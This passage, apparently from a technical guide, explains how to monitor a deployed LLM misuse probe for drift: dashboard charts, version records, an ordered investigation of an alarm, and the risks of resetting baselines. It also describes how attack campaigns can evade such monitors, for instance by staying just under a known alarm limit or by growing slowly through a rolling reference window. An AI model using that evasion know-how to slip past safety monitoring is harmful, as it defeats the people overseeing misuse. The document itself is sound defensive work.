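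Harmless changes in traffic also set off alarms. If product launches, news events and large customers' projects cause another 20 alarms a year, the share of alarms caused by misuse campaigns falls from 21% to 9%, and the time spent per campaign found rises to 66 hours. Stricter limits would remove few of these alarms if the changes are large, because the traffic really has changed.

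## How do the tests fit together on a dashboard, and what follows an alarm?

No single statistic can distinguish between a model change, harmless drift and an attack campaign, so a monitoring team needs several charts and an agreed order of checks to follow when a chart raises an alarm. No one seems to have published a trial of such a complete procedure on a live misuse probe, so the case for it rests on evidence about the individual checks.

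### Seven charts

A small dashboard for the running example could contain the following charts.

| Chart | Question | Normal day |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges served and scored | Did every exchange get a score? | One million of each |
| Flag rate, plus escalation rate if there is a second stage | Is the detector flagging more or less than usual? | 500 flags |
| Upper score quantiles | Have the highest scores moved, including those just below the threshold? | Top 0.05% begins at the threshold |
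| KS statistic with a minimum size | Has ordinary traffic changed? | Well below 0.01 |
| Benign and harmful canaries | Has the system changed? | Scores match the last run |
| Flags by segment | Where did the change happen? | 320 from security-related coding, 180 from the rest |
| Labelled precision | How many flags are correct? | About 12 in 100 |

The count of exchanges served has to come from outside the detector's logs, such as from billing records. A chart built only from classifier logs would have shown no gap during the contractor incident that The Next Web reported, although the affected platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. Each platform also needs its own count, because one unmonitored platform may be a small share of the total.

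In a two-stage system, the escalation rate can show drift that the flag rate doesn't. If the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates rose from 5.5% to 7% while the flag rate stayed level, the probe's scores would probably have drifted, and the second classifier would be clearing the extra exchanges. For Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so the probe alone decides on very low and very high scores, and a language model decides on the scores in between. If all scores rise, some exchanges enter the middle band from below while others leave it at the top, so the escalation rate may change much less than the scores. The team should therefore count the exchanges in all three bands.

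The segment chart should show the largest accounts separately. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines three one-hour windows of logs from a public platform, in which the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of the requests. When traffic is this concentrated, one customer's new project could shift every chart that combines all accounts. A threshold for the study's own detector also did not transfer from one busy hour to another.

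Reviewers should label a sample of flags every week, even without an alarm, so that the team has earlier labels for comparison. After an alarm, they can relabel some old flags mixed in with the new ones to check that their standards have not changed.

The missing-scores and canary charts barely vary when nothing is wrong, so they use little of the false-alarm budget. The team can allocate most of the budget to the charts of live traffic.

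### Version records

Suppose a model update reaches 30% of the servers and doubles the flag rate there, from 0.05% to 0.1%. The old version then produces 350 flags and the new one 300, for a total of 650. The total alone looks the same as it would in an attack, but if the team stores the model version with every score, it can split the count by version and find the cause within minutes.

A useful record identifies the weights, the configuration, the prompt template, the probe with its rule for combining tokens, and the threshold. A short code for each combination adds only a few megabytes a day. The model's name alone isn't enough, because other things can change with the model. Of the 18 pairs of models that Shire and Kim numbered, seven also differed in configuration, such as maximum text length, and in three the text around the user's prompt changed too.

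The record should include the threshold because changing it alters the number of flags without altering any scores. If an engineer lowered the threshold on the morning of the alarm, the team can apply the old threshold to that day's stored scores and recount the flags. A count of 500 flags would mean that the threshold change explains the whole rise.

The comparison rule matters because rounded scores may equal the threshold exactly. An early threshold record for *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* counted such ties as alarms, but the final version did not. No test score equalled a threshold, so the results stayed the same. The paper also argues that an error rate holds only for the score, the unit and the population on which it was measured. If any of these changes, using the same error rate requires either new calibration or an assumption that the change made no difference.

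Scores from a new probe are hard to compare with scores from the old one, but probes take so little compute that the team can run both on the same traffic for a week. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists version control for monitors among the unsolved problems, including gaps in how teams carry over thresholds and baselines when a model changes.

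### Investigating the day with 650 flags

The next table gives the typical result of each check. It assumes that the rise has one cause.

| Check | Model or system change | Harmless drift | Attack campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and releases | Rise starts with a release, in the new version only | Rise appears in all versions | Rise appears in all versions |
| Canaries | Scores move | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same |
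| Traffic mix | Flag rates change in many groups | A group with a high flag rate grows | The flag rate rises within a few groups |
| Accounts and prompts | Many unrelated accounts | Many unrelated accounts | Few or linked accounts, similar prompts |
| 100 labelled flags | About 10 harmful | About 9 harmful | About 32 harmful |
| Response | Revalidate the detector | Update the reference | Open a misuse investigation |

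The checks run roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. However, reviewers should read the most alarming flags immediately, without waiting for the earlier checks, because a single exchange can be enough to justify a misuse investigation.

The team checks the logs first because a logging fault could make the rest of the work pointless. If the software recorded every flagged exchange twice for 30% of the day, 500 real flags would become 650 records. Counting unique exchange identifiers would reveal the duplicates, and the team would then repair the log and recount. If the log is sound, the team splits the flags by version and compares when the rise began with when recent releases went out.

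Next, the team replays the canaries on each group of servers. If the canaries' scores have moved, the detector needs revalidation, but the investigation may not be over. Suppose flags have risen by 150 a day, and the team rescores a sample of older exchanges and estimates that an update added 44 of them. The other 106 would remain unexplained, and an attack campaign could still be behind them.

If the canaries are stable, the team checks whether the extra flags come from growth in certain kinds of traffic or from higher flag rates within them. If security-related coding has grown to 15% of traffic and that growth explains all 150 extra flags, the likely cause is harmless drift, though the team should still label some flags from that group. If the group is the same size but its flag rate has risen, an attack is more likely, and the team next examines the accounts behind those flags.

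A search for groups of similar accounts can help with this, although harmless groups also behave alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a detector for accounts that jointly collect a model's answers to train another model. The detector compares the text of users' prompts and does not use a probe. The tests added artificial campaigns to real chat logs. Harmless groups that ran a public set of maths questions from three or ten accounts set off the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as an extraction campaign did.

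When the detector found a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to that campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator who banned only those accounts would leave most of the campaign running. It would be better to start from confirmed accounts and look for others like them. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of them, although it was also given the campaign's size in advance. The tests were also easier than real traffic. In the main tests, the campaign supplied 14% to 50% of the accounts. When it supplied 2.5% or less, no detector combined a low false-alarm rate with good detection.

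The last check is to label 100 of the day's flags. If 32 are harmful, compared with the usual 12, the team should open a misuse investigation unless one is already open. A count near 9 supports harmless drift, provided the canaries were stable. If about 20 are harmful, the team should label more flags and leave the reference and the threshold unchanged for now.

### What each response involves

To update the reference, the team starts a new window after the change and records the reason. If the coding share stays at 15%, the team should now expect about 650 flags a day. It should keep the old reference for later comparisons and add prompts from the larger group to the benign canaries. Harmless drift may also call for a better detector, because the current one now flags 150 more benign exchanges a day.

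Revalidation means measuring the false-positive and true-positive rates again. If the false-positive rate has moved, the team can set a new threshold using benign prompts that resemble the service's own traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which thresholds set on prompts from a different population failed to restore the intended rate. If the detector then catches too few of the harmful canaries, the team has to retrain the probe or undo the release.

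A misuse investigation starts by preserving the evidence and restricting the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions one such restriction, an option to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Confirmed attacks should then go into the harmful canary set so later replays test for them.

Naveed and colleagues found that automated responses mostly block outputs or retrain the model, and rarely depend on the cause. They recommend a catalogue that links each diagnosed cause and its severity to an action. Staff would approve the actions at first, and software would take over only those that had proved reliable. Automatic retraining looks especially risky for a misuse probe, because an undiagnosed misuse campaign could enter the training data as normal traffic.

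### Why resetting too early hides the problem

Suppose the team treats 650 flags a day as the new normal before it knows the cause. With four times the Poisson variance and a strict level of 1 in 6,000, the upper alarm limit rises from 660 to about 833. If the cause was an attack campaign, the campaign could add another 180 flags a day without triggering an alarm. A matching lower limit would be about 467, so the return to 500 flags when the campaign ended would not trigger an alarm either.

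Raising the detector threshold until the count returns to 500 would make the flag chart look normal again, but it is worse because it also lets more attacks through. Suppose the rise came from more attacks with known methods, so that 210 of the 650 flags are harmful. If harmful and benign flags have the same score distribution, the higher threshold keeps 77% of each. The detector then catches about 162 of the day's 350 attacks instead of 210, and its true-positive rate falls from 60% to 46%. The loss would be smaller if the attacks score higher than the benign flags.

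Shire and Kim measured a similar effect after model updates. They set the new threshold at the same percentile of recent traffic scores as the old threshold had before the update. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after, this kept the false-positive rate close to its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the true-positive rate was 20% to 32%, compared with 35% to 72% for thresholds set on stored benign prompts. The effect would be weaker but in the same direction in the running example, where only one exchange in 10,000 is normally harmful.

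Automatic updates to the reference have the same weakness. Khilar's detectors took their limits from the previous eight weeks of traffic. When a campaign grew slowly through those weeks, detection rates fell sharply for every detector and almost to zero for two of them. Never updating doesn't work either, since limits set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. The reference has to change from time to time, but a person should first find out why the traffic changed.

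### What practitioners describe, and how well they have tested it

The most common techniques in Naveed and colleagues' review are setting thresholds, collecting system data, sending automatic alerts and displaying dashboards. For detection, most sources describe fixed limits, distances between distributions, rule-based checks or language models that grade outputs. Some describe statistical tests, so the charts above are fairly conventional.

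Methods for finding the cause of an alarm are much less developed. Finding the cause is the most widely reported challenge (31 sources), just ahead of unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30), but only a few approaches address it. Staff still do most of this work by reading logs and examining subgroups. No source describes monitoring the whole system, from incoming data to effects on users. On the day with 650 flags, existing tools would therefore help more with raising the alarm than with explaining it.

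There is little evidence that these approaches work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The count of 45 partly reflects what the researchers chose to include, since 42 of those sources come from outside the academic literature, mostly from product websites. But the lack of evidence is greatest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. A vendor's customer numbers don't measure whether its product's alarms are correct.

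One of the few live evaluations is of Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues quote production figures from that work for refusals and extra computation, but these figures describe the detector's behaviour and do not test drift monitoring.

### What AI developers have published

Anthropic and Google have published a good deal about their misuse detectors but little about monitoring them for drift. Cunningham and colleagues give flag and escalation rates for the newer system and credit a colleague with supporting classifier monitoring in real-world traffic, but the main text of their paper does not describe a drift test. Kramár and colleagues ran their tests of changed traffic offline.

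Anthropic's report on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse describes safeguards around the detectors: rewards for people who report jailbreaks, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and several "rapid response options". An Anthropic risk report lists offline monitoring separately from real-time classifiers.

No public account appears to give the reference window, drift statistic, alarm limit or false-alarm rate for a deployed misuse probe. Companies may still have these, and they have good reason to keep some details private. An attacker who knew that the limit was 660 flags could try to keep a campaign just below it. A company could still publish how many drift alarms it investigated in a year and what caused them, which would help attackers much less.
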